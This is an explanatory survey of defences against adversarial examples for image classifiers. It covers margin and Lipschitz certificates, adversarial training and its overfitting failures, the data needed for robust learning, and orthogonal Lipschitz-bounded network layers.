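# Per-query smoothing against adversarial examples, compared with adversarial training and randomized smoothing

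## Adversarial examples, margins and smoothness

Per-query smoothing is a family of defences for machine-learning classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs such as photographs into a fixed list of classes. It is intended to protect them against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. These defences try to make the classifier's output change slowly near each input, and they work out how to do so from that input when it arrives. Two older defences have the same aim but use different methods. In adversarial training, the developer trains the model on adversarial versions of its training images. In randomized smoothing, the deployed model takes a majority vote over noisy copies of its input.

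### The attack

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. They made AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, assign the label "ostrich" to a varied set of pictures it had originally classified correctly. These results disproved the common assumption that a network which classifies an image correctly also classifies all very similar images correctly.

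Random noise is a much weaker test than adversarial changes. When Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to pictures of handwritten digits, the digits became hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) therefore refers to "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations".

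To define a "small" change, we choose a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change, and a perturbation budget ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the image. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel a little. Neither norm is a good model of human eyesight, as Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, but each makes the threat explicit enough to test and to prove things about.

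Most of the experiments use images from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. The usual version of ImageNet holds more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks commonly receive them at 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers and an ImageNet image at that size is a list of about 150,000.

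The number of colour values in an image matters when comparing budgets. If the values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker changes each of the 3,072 values by 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 256-step scale, the change has an ℓ∞ size of 0.03 and an ℓ2 size of 1.74. Results for the two norms therefore cannot be compared as if the budgets were the same.

It also explains much of why the attack works. Suppose the score is just a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers, with every weight either 0.1 or −0.1, and the attacker moves each number by 0.01. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.06. If the attacker matches each direction to the sign of its weight, the changes add up and the score shifts by 3.07. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the vulnerability of neural networks to their near-linear behaviour. Zhao gives the same account in general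 form, arguing that many harmless-looking changes that push the same way can outweigh the margin by which the classifier favours the right answer.

To match those signs, the attacker has to know the weights. The standard assumption is that the attacker knows them, along with the network's design and any defence around it. The attacker can then compute the gradient, which gives the direction to move each pixel to raise the model's error fastest. A common attack takes many small steps along the gradient and, whenever a step leaves the budget, moves back to the nearest permitted point. An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence under test. Keeping the model secret protects it less than one might expect. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, describe a case in which attackers used their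 own network to prepare images that fooled the commercial service Clarifai, without knowing its model or training data.

### Margin, slope and a guarantee

A classifier usually computes one score per class and returns the class with the highest score. Its margin M at an input is the highest score minus the second highest. To change the answer, an attacker must change the input enough to reduce the margin to zero. The size of the change needed depends on M and on how fast the scores can change with the input.

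The Lipschitz constant, L, measures this speed. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change, so that for any two inputs x and x′

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂,

where F(x) is the list of scores. If the inequality holds over all inputs, L is a global constant. If it holds only among inputs in some neighbourhood, L is a local constant for that neighbourhood. For a single differentiable score, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) note in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, the constant is simply the length of the steepest gradient anywhere in the region. "Smoothness" here means a small Lipschitz constant, which is not quite what the word means in calculus. It is a property of the scores, too, and not of the final label, which has to jump at the border between two classes.

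Margin and Lipschitz constant together give a guarantee, and the derivation is short. Let an attacker add a change δ to an input that the network assigns to class c, and pick any rival class. Write a for the fall in the score of c and b for the rise in the rival's score. The rival can overtake only if a + b is at least M. But a and b are two entries in the list of score changes, and the length of that whole list is at most L‖δ‖₂, so √(a² + b²) is at most L‖δ‖₂ as well. For any two numbers, a + b is at most √2 · √(a² + b²). Therefore a change of answer requires

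M ≤ a + b ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²) ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂,

and no change shorter than **M / (√2 · L)** can alter the prediction.

That distance is a certified radius around the input, within which the prediction provably stays the same. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) used this certificate to protect fairly large networks. It adds almost no computation at prediction time, because the margin comes with the prediction and L needs computing only once. The factor √2 covers the attacker's best case, in which the change lowers the winning score and raises the rival's by equal amounts. For ℓ∞ distances, with L measured in that norm too, the divisor becomes 2L, since each of the two scores may then move by L times the size of the change. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that these radii are the largest that the margin and L alone can guarantee,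 because some function with the same margin and L changes its prediction at exactly that distance.

Knowing more about the function, such as a local bound on its slope, allows a larger certified radius. Hein and Andriushchenko bound the slope of the difference between two scores inside a ball of radius R around the input. Their certified radius is the margin divided by that bound, or R, whichever is smaller. It is capped at R because the bound may not hold outside the ball. Suppose the margin is 1. If the slope stays below 1 within a distance of 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5, although the division alone would give 1. If widening the ball to a distance of 1 brings in a region where the slope reaches 4, the certified radius falls to 0.25. The method therefore uses the R that gives the largest certified radius.

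Hein and Andriushchenko preferred the local version. They argued that an ideal robust classifier would have nearly flat scores across each class and steep changes in the narrow zones between classes. Its global constant would reflect only those steep zones, so it would give poor certificates even for images far from them. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than a global bound calculated in the usual way.

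It is less clear how much of such a gap comes from using local constants. The usual calculation multiplies the constants of a network's layers, which assumes that the worst case in every layer can occur at once, so the result is often far above the true global constant. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the two effects separately on a small digit-recognition network with ordinary training. The median certified radius, from a close variant of the formula above, was 0.012, while the median adversarial change found by an attack was 0.97, about eighty times larger. They attributed a factor of about 40 to the calculated bound exceeding the true global constant, 1.13 to the difference between global and local constants, and the remaining 1.82 to the gap between the local certificate and the attack. These are estimates, because they had to search for the steepest slopes and may have missed some.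 Still, most of the loss on that network came from overestimating the global constant, and little came from using a global constant instead of a local one.

### Why a large margin proves nothing by itself

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, compare two classifiers on a single CIFAR-10 image. One is a ResNet-56, a standard 56-layer image network, and the other is a 1-Lipschitz network, built so that L cannot exceed 1. The ResNet-56 has a seemingly large margin of 10.2 on the image, but moving the image in the direction in which that margin falls fastest reduces it to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

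By the formula, a radius of 0.24 with L = 1 corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34. That is one-thirtieth of the ResNet-56's margin of 10.2, yet this network's prediction stays the same over more than three times the distance. The formula also implies that the ResNet-56 has a Lipschitz constant of at least 100, because with a smaller constant it could not lose its whole margin over so short a distance.

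The 0.24 distance is proved for every direction, but the 0.07 comes from a two-dimensional slice through the space of images, so the nearest error may be closer than that. One image also cannot show how the two networks compare in general.

A network's margins are informative about its robustness only relative to its Lipschitz constant. Multiplying all of the network's scores by 100 makes both the margins and the Lipschitz constant 100 times larger, so their ratio stays the same. Every prediction also stays the same, as does the distance an input must move before its prediction changes.

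The guarantee covers only very small changes to an image. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 distance of 0.24 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each number by about one step on the 256-step scale. An attacker may instead concentrate the change on a few pixels.

### Three kinds of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. A defender also wants to know the true robust accuracy at a budget ε, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change within ε. This is usually infeasible to compute for networks of useful size. Deciding exactly whether a harmful change exists is NP-complete for the common networks built from ReLU units (units that pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero), so the computing time can increase very rapidly as the network grows.

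Researchers therefore bound true robust accuracy from above and below. Accuracy under attack, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the attacks tried so far, is an upper bound because a better attack might break more of them. Certified accuracy, the share that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε, is a lower bound because an input without a large enough certificate may still be safe. For example, if a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, an attack makes it misclassify 30 of those, and 45 have a certified radius of at least ε, then its true robust accuracy is between 45% and 60%.

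The upper bound has often been loose. Tsuzuku and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Athalye and co-workers that many defences newly accepted at a leading machine-learning conference did not protect their networks adequately. Adversarial training provides no certificate, so papers on it normally report accuracy under attack, whereas papers on randomized smoothing normally report certified accuracy. The difference between the two figures therefore does not measure a difference in robustness.

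A certificate also establishes only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate only guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. For this reason, certified accuracy counts only the inputs that the model also classifies correctly. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything has an unlimited certified radius at every input but a certified accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10, so a certified radius means little without certified accuracy.

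### Where to impose smoothness

A developer who wants the scores to change slowly has to decide where they should do so.

One option is to constrain the model around the training points, as adversarial training does. It penalises errors within the perturbation budget around each training image and places no direct constraint on the model anywhere else.

Lipschitz-bounded networks, such as the 1-Lipschitz network above, have a single limit on how fast their output can change across the whole input space. Randomized smoothing with one noise level also has such a limit, which depends only on the amount of noise and not on the underlying model.

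The remaining choice is to smooth around the query, meaning the input that the deployed model has to classify. In work on black-box attacks, "query" instead means an input that an attacker sends to learn about the model. A per-query method might choose a noise level for the particular image, or adjust the image or the model before answering. It doesn't need to handle regions where no input ever arrives, and it can act in regions that the training data never covered. But an attacker may have already altered the query, and could then influence any settings the method derives from it.

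## How adversarial training smooths a model near its training points

Adversarial training minimises a loss measured only near the training images, but the finished network also resists attacks on many images it has never seen. The common objection that adversarial training protects a model only near its training images is therefore partly true.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem. Given n training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the developer looks for network weights θ that minimise

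(1/n) · Σᵢ max ℓ(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ), where the maximum runs over every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. It is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90%, and about 1.2 when it is 30%.

Finding the maximum inside the sum means attacking one image with the weights held fixed. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), the many-step gradient attack described earlier. It starts from a random point within the budget and, for an ℓ∞ budget, moves every colour value by the same fixed amount at each step. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255.

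The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images with their original labels. The developer changes the weights slightly to lower the loss, then attacks the next batch of images using the new weights. Each weight update treats δ as fixed, even though the worst δ depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this by showing that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst δ is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. Neural networks with ReLU units don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly, and the search finds only an approximate maximum, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

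A short calculation in Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, explains why this training makes the model smoother. If the loss is nearly linear across the ℓ∞ ball around an image, the worst loss in the ball is about

ℓ(x) + ε · ‖∇ₓℓ‖₁,

where the last factor adds up the absolute slopes of the loss over all the colour values. Minimising the worst loss therefore penalises a steep slope at each training image. With ε = 8/255, a summed slope of 50 adds about 1.6 to the loss, and reducing the slope to 5 reduces that addition to 0.16. The network can also lower its worst-case loss by widening its margin, so the training doesn't impose any particular Lipschitz constant.

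Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a wide network on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training, and its accuracy under a 20-step attack was 45.8%.

### When the inner search misses the worst change

If the true worst-case loss at an image were below 0.69 (ln 2), no change within the budget could alter the prediction, because the correct class would keep more than half of the probability. The search cannot prove that the worst-case loss is this low. It might find a loss of 0.4 when another change in the same ball would raise the loss to 1.2, which is enough for a different class to win. Brau and colleagues therefore describe adversarial training as minimising a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and this is why it gives no certificate.

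The error can be very large when the search is weak. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single full-size step. Li and Yu trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, and it scored 78.4% against FGSM but 0.0% against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. The same type of network trained with a seven-step search scored 50.1% against FGSM and 43.9% against the same PGD attack.

Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. In Li and Yu's experiments it happened within a single pass through the data, just as the loss surface around the training images became strongly curved. On a curved surface, one large step can land at a point with low loss and miss points in the ball where the loss is much higher. The network then trains on harmless examples and stops improving where it is weak. Li and Yu added a penalty for curvature, which let them keep a one-step search. Their network scored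 45.8% against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. A ten-step method scored 46.4% but needed about thirty times as much computing.

There is fairly good evidence that searches with many steps do better. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were tightly clustered with no outliers. They acknowledged that there could still be isolated worse points that gradient methods rarely find. More searching also lowered accuracy somewhat, from 93.2% against one run of 40 steps to 89.3% against twenty runs of 100 steps, for their network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

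### What the objective leaves unconstrained

Each term in the objective evaluates the network within ε of one training image, so two networks that agree in all of these regions have the same training loss, even if they differ elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues stated the ideal objective as an average over the whole distribution of images the model might receive, but a developer has only a sample from that distribution.

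CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. A new photograph falls inside the ball around one of them only if all 3,072 of its colour values are within eight steps of that image's values, which will hardly ever happen unless the two are near-duplicates. Together the balls fill less than 10⁻³⁶⁰⁰ of the space of possible images, although this fraction exaggerates the problem because most possible images look like random static.

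The unconstrained space leaves plenty of room for a good classifier. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured ℓ∞ distances between CIFAR-10 images from different classes. The closest pair of training images was 0.212 apart, and no test image was closer than 0.220 to a training image of another class. Both distances are about seven times the usual budget of 0.031, so balls of that radius around images of different classes don't overlap.

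Yang and colleagues proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when classes are separated in this way. Suppose any two classes are at least 2r apart. A classifier can score each class by the distance from the input to the nearest possible member of that class, divided by r, and choose the class with the lowest score. At a genuine image, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. Moving the image by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so the correct class still has the lowest score.

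A developer would need to know every possible member of each class to build this classifier, but has only the training images. The theorem therefore shows that a robust classifier exists, but not how to learn one.

### Accuracy under attack on new images

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network that classified nearly all of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly even under attack. On test images, its accuracy under attack was 47%, about 50 percentage points lower. Its accuracy on unattacked test images was about 87%, so most of that gap appeared only under attack.

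The network resisted the attack on almost half of the test images, although hardly any of them can have been inside a training ball. This is evidence against the objection. The same weights process every image, so changes that flatten the loss around one picture of a horse also affect other pictures of horses. But the network had only about half as much protection on test images as on training images, which is evidence for the objection.

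Training for longer can make that loss worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked test performance throughout adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack peaked at 56.8% shortly after they first reduced the size of the weight updates. It then fell to 48.6%, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets they tried, including SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

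| Dataset | Norm and budget | Best test accuracy under attack | Accuracy at end of training |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |
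| ImageNet | ℓ2, 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% |

The best figures are slightly optimistic, because Rice and colleagues used the test images to identify the peaks. The ImageNet results also fluctuated a lot from one pass to the next. Even so, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attack fell substantially, and tracking clean accuracy would not have revealed the drop, since it rose slightly from 86.1% to 86.6%.

Robust overfitting has a different cause from catastrophic overfitting. In catastrophic overfitting, the network adapts to the weak attack used in training, so a stronger attack on the training images exposes the problem. Robust overfitting appears under the same attack used in training, but only on images outside the training set.

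The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training with early stopping performed as well as TRADES, a newer method that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images. Adding unlabelled images sometimes improved on early stopping but gave unstable results, and none of the other remedies they tried was clearly better.

*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) gives some theoretical support for stopping early. It studies an idealised model of very wide networks that learn to predict a number from noisy data. With early stopping, these networks achieve the best possible rate of error under attack, but if training continues until they fit the noise, that error grows without limit. The theorem covers ordinary rather than adversarial training, so it supports the explanation for robust overfitting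 only by analogy.

Yang and colleagues directly measured the local smoothness of networks trained with several methods, and found that adversarial training and two of its variants gave the smoothest and most robust networks. These three methods also had large gaps between training and test accuracy, with and without an attack. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gaps for the two variants and made the networks smoother around test images. Since dropout doesn't add new balls to the objective, smoothness at new images must depend on both the number of training images and how well the network generalises.

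### Why robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt and colleagues found a simple setting in which learning to resist attacks requires many more examples than learning to classify clean inputs. Each input is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1. Each number is the sum of a class average and random noise. The averages have a typical size of 1 and opposite signs in the two classes, and the noise has a standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4).

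A single labelled example is enough to classify clean inputs with 99% accuracy. The learner multiplies the example's numbers by its label, then uses the results as weights to compute a weighted sum for each new input. The true signal contributes about d to that sum. The noise terms largely cancel because their signs are random.

An attacker can prevent the cancellation. By moving every number by ε against the sign of its weight, the attacker lowers the sum by ε times the total size of the weights. Most of each weight is noise of size σ, so the sum falls by about ε · d · σ, which can be far more than the signal d. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n. The attack then fails only if

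ε · d · σ/√n < d, which means n > ε²σ².

Since σ² is proportional to √d, the number of examples needed grows as ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, the expected error under attack is close to one half, which is no better than guessing. √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 388 for an ImageNet image. The requirement therefore grows with image size, but these figures can't be used to work out how many photographs a real network needs.

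The structure of the data also matters. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a similar problem in which every number is either +1 or −1. Rounding each number to the nearer of the two values removes any small change, so a robust classifier needs no more examples than an ordinary one. MNIST images are almost entirely black and white, which may explain why networks resist attacks much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

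*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a much harder case. Each input has many large numbers, all +1 or −1, and one tiny number whose sign gives the label. The pattern of large numbers also determines the label, but through an arbitrary lookup table. An ordinary classifier can use the tiny number to label every unaltered input correctly. If an attacker sets that number to zero, the classifier can reliably label only the patterns in its training data. Each additional large number doubles the number of possible patterns, so the number of training examples needed for robust classification grows exponentially.

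They also proved that enough data always solves the problem if some robust classifier exists. Suppose a training image lies within δ of a test image of the same class, and every image of another class is at least 2δ from the test image. If an attacker moves the test image by δ/2, it will be within 1.5δ of the training image and at least 1.5δ from every image of another class. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image will still label it correctly, except in an exact tie.

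The theorem guarantees 99% accuracy under attack with 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ training images, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For CIFAR-10-sized images and δ = 0.1, that is 37 · 10³⁰⁷² images. This is a worst-case figure, and real photographs have far more structure than the worst case. If robustness depended on having a training image this close to every test image, the networks of Schmidt and colleagues could not have reached 47% with 50,000 images.

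Prach and Lampert found that more training data reliably improved robustness in their experiments on real images. They worked mainly with 1-Lipschitz networks, whose slope has the same limit everywhere. These networks could also fit their training images robustly and then do much worse on new ones. The gap in robustness between training and test images therefore also occurs without adversarial training. Limiting the slope everywhere doesn't remove it, because the network still needs a large enough margin in favour of the right class at a new image.

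### Adding hundreds of millions of images

Developers can also use image generators to produce more training data. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) trained a network on 300 million different generated images, mixed with real CIFAR-10 photographs. The network reached 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, where the previous best was 71.07%. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, partly because a ten-step attack makes each training update require about nine times as much computation.

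Another of their networks was trained only on generated images, so none of its training balls was centred on a real photograph, yet it scored 71.7%. The image generators had been trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, so some generated images may have been close to real training images, but the test photographs were new. This is strong evidence that adversarial training can protect a network on images beyond those used in training.

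Progress by this route is slow, however. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted the results with a formula of the type

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. The other letters are constants, some of which depend on the quality of the generated images. The fitted formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, and that getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations. That is roughly a billion times the computing used for their best network, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available at the time. An extrapolation this long cannot be precise, and a better training method could change it. It does suggest that simply adding more data and computing to the present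 method is not a practical way to close the gap.

Part of the remaining error comes from the test itself. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had misclassified. Assuming that people would get all the other images right, average human accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. Bartoldson and colleagues used the human answers and GPT-4's to judge that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Without those images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49%.

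These altered images also limit what the separation result of Yang and colleagues shows. CIFAR-10 photographs of different classes are far apart, but an attacker can create an image that isn't in the dataset. Some changes within the usual budget can evidently make people see a small, blurry picture of one animal as a different animal. The three human judges all worked on the project, so the estimate of 727 is rough.

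### Norms and budgets outside the training objective

A developer has to choose one norm and one budget for the inner search, and the training objective does not cover changes outside them. Training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) covers every ℓ2 change of length up to 8/255, because such a change cannot move any colour value by more than its own length. But an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 could change one value by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit.

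Mądry and colleagues tested their networks on changes they had not trained for. The MNIST network, trained for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, lost accuracy sharply once the changes were slightly larger. It stayed fairly accurate under ℓ2 changes as large as 4.5, which could confuse a person. But they measured this with PGD alone, so a different attack might find many more errors.

Li and Yu's experiments on CIFAR-10 also show that some robustness transfers between norms. When they ran the same ℓ2 attack on networks trained with different ℓ∞ searches, the network trained with seven-step PGD kept 71.0% accuracy, while the FGSM network that had suffered catastrophic overfitting fell to 0.0%. The difference between the networks is more informative than the 71.0%, which depends on the size of the change allowed in the ℓ2 attack.

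Adversarial training also protects against random changes. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models on seven datasets and found that adversarial training usually improved resistance to random changes more than methods designed for that purpose. However, it lowered clean accuracy and widened the gap between training and test performance. Random changes are a much easier test than an attack in a new norm, so this result doesn't show that the network would resist an attacker who ignores the budget used in training.

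### A learning method with a guarantee for new inputs

Adversarial training gives no guarantee about a new input, even when it works well there. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) presents a learning method that does give a guarantee for a restricted mathematical problem. The method combines a constraint similar to adversarial training with averaging over Gaussian noise.

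Lange and colleagues measure fragility as the probability that a randomly drawn input lies within an ℓ2 distance r of a point where the classifier gives a different answer. A direct approach would fit a polynomial to the labels while limiting how much it varies within each ball of radius r, but finding its highest and lowest values in a ball exactly is NP-hard. They therefore fit a polynomial Q(x, a) with an extra input a. The score at x is Q(x, 0), and Q(x, r) and Q(x, −r) serve as upper and lower limits on the scores within distance r.

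To make these limits valid, they require that

‖∇ₓQ‖₂ ≤ ∂Q/∂a,

so that Q never changes faster with x than it rises with a. Start at (x, r), then move x towards any point at distance r while lowering a to zero at the same speed. The movement in x can raise Q by no more than the fall in a lowers it, so the score at the destination cannot exceed Q(x, r). The same argument in reverse gives the lower limit. The fitted polynomial satisfies the condition only approximately and on average, so Lange and colleagues then smooth it with Gaussian noise, which makes the limits reliable enough for their proof. A random threshold turns the smoothed score into a yes-or-no answer.

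We compare the learned classifier with all classifiers for which a random input lies within r of the decision boundary with probability at most K · r, for every r. The learned classifier's error rate is at most ε above that of the best of these, where ε is a chosen error tolerance, not an attack budget. The probability that a random input lies within r of the learned classifier's own boundary is at most a constant times K · r. The guarantee applies to new inputs drawn from the distribution, because the slope condition doesn't involve labels and the method can impose it away from the labelled examples.

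The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs and only two classes, so it doesn't cover neural networks trained on photographs. The running time is also far too long for images. Even when K · r is no larger than about ε, the number of steps grows roughly as d raised to the power K²/ε². For K = 1, an allowed excess error of 10% and a CIFAR-10-sized input, that is about 10³⁴⁹ steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In the same range of K · r, though, the time bound nearly matches the best known bound for learning these classifiers without any robustness guarantee, so the guarantee adds little to the running time.

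## Networks with one smoothness bound for every input

Unlike an adversarially trained network, a Lipschitz-bounded network provides robustness certificates, because the developer knows a global limit on its slope before any query arrives. It is hard to find a limit that is both valid and close to the true Lipschitz constant.

### Multiplying the layers' constants

A network applies its layers one after another. If one layer can lengthen a change by a factor of at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together can lengthen it by at most L₁ · L₂. For a network F with K layers, therefore,

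Lip(F) ≤ L₁ · L₂ · … · L_K,

where Lip(F) is the network's true Lipschitz constant.

Each layer's constant is fairly easy to compute. Most layers multiply a list of numbers by a matrix of weights W. The ℓ2 constant of such a layer is the largest singular value of W, which is the largest factor by which W can multiply a list's ℓ2 length. Convolutions, which slide a small filter across an image, are also matrix multiplications. ReLU units have a constant of 1. Computing the exact constant of a whole network is NP-hard, so the product of the layers' constants is an attractive substitute.

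The product of the layers' constants is often far larger than the network's true constant, because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. Together the layers leave every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. A certificate based on the product would be four times too small. In a network of thirty layers, fifteen such pairs would make it about a billion times too small.

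Activation units cause a similar error. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) gives the example of |x|, which a small network can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its slope is never steeper than 1, because only one of the two units is active at a time. The layer product is 2, because it treats both units as active together. Huster and colleagues proved that, for ℓ∞ distances, no ReLU network that computes |x| has a layer product below 2.

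Better calculations can recover some of the loss. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes SeqLip, which accounts for how the directions of greatest stretch line up between neighbouring layers. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, go through the layers in order and track how far each unit's input can move within a ball around one query. As the ball shrinks, their bound approaches the network's slope at the centre. They tested the method on randomly generated and MNIST-trained networks, which are much simpler than the leading photograph classifiers.

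### Layers that preserve length

A developer can instead design the layers so that the product of their constants is close to the network's true constant. Scaling each layer until its constant is 1 isn't enough, because in the two-layer example that would shrink the margins by the same factor as the product and leave the certificate four times too small.

Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so all its singular values are 1. The product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the layer product is exact for the matrices. The activation units can still lose information, since ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Many designs therefore replace ReLU with MaxMin, which only reorders each pair of numbers to put the larger first. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that networks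 designed for Lipschitz control have a layer product close to their true constant.

One way to obtain nearly orthogonal matrices is to add a penalty to the training loss:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix, β sets the strength of the penalty, and the squared norm adds up the squares of all the entries. The penalty is zero only when W is orthogonal. Brau and colleagues trace this approach to Parseval networks, which Cisse and co-workers introduced in 2017. Because the penalty competes with the classification loss, training usually ends near an orthogonal matrix and not exactly at one. The developer then still needs a valid bound on each layer's constant.

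Reparameterization makes the constraint exact. The developer trains an unrestricted matrix V, and a fixed formula turns it into an orthogonal matrix W. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

If V is a single column with entries 1 and 2, then VᵀV = 5 and the formula gives

| W | Column 1 | Column 2 |
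|---|---:|---:|
| Row 1 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Row 2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

This matrix turns the change (3, 4), which has length 5, into (−1.4, −4.8), which also has length 5. It is a reflection that reverses the part of the change along V and leaves the rest unchanged. If a training step moves V to (1, 1), the formula gives a different reflection, which is also orthogonal. Ordinary gradient descent on V therefore never breaks the constraint.

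A matrix V with several columns reflects several directions at once. A single such layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, but networks with many of them performed about as well as or better than networks with other orthogonal layers in Lai and colleagues' experiments. Their formula also avoids the truncated approximations in some earlier designs, which could leave a layer's constant above 1. But for convolutions, the layer has to apply the formula after a Fourier transform, which adds computation.

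The remaining approach changes the training algorithm itself. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, start with orthogonal matrices and change them only in ways that keep them orthogonal. They take the part of the gradient that points along the set of orthogonal matrices, turn it into a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A, and replace W with W · exp(A), where

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

For any such A, exp(A) is orthogonal. In two dimensions it is a rotation by a small angle. Computing the whole series takes a lot of computation, so Hu and colleagues stop after a few terms when the update is small. For a rotation of 0.03 radians, they would stop at the A²/2 term, and stopping there lengthens every list by about one part in ten million. These errors accumulate, so they reset each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

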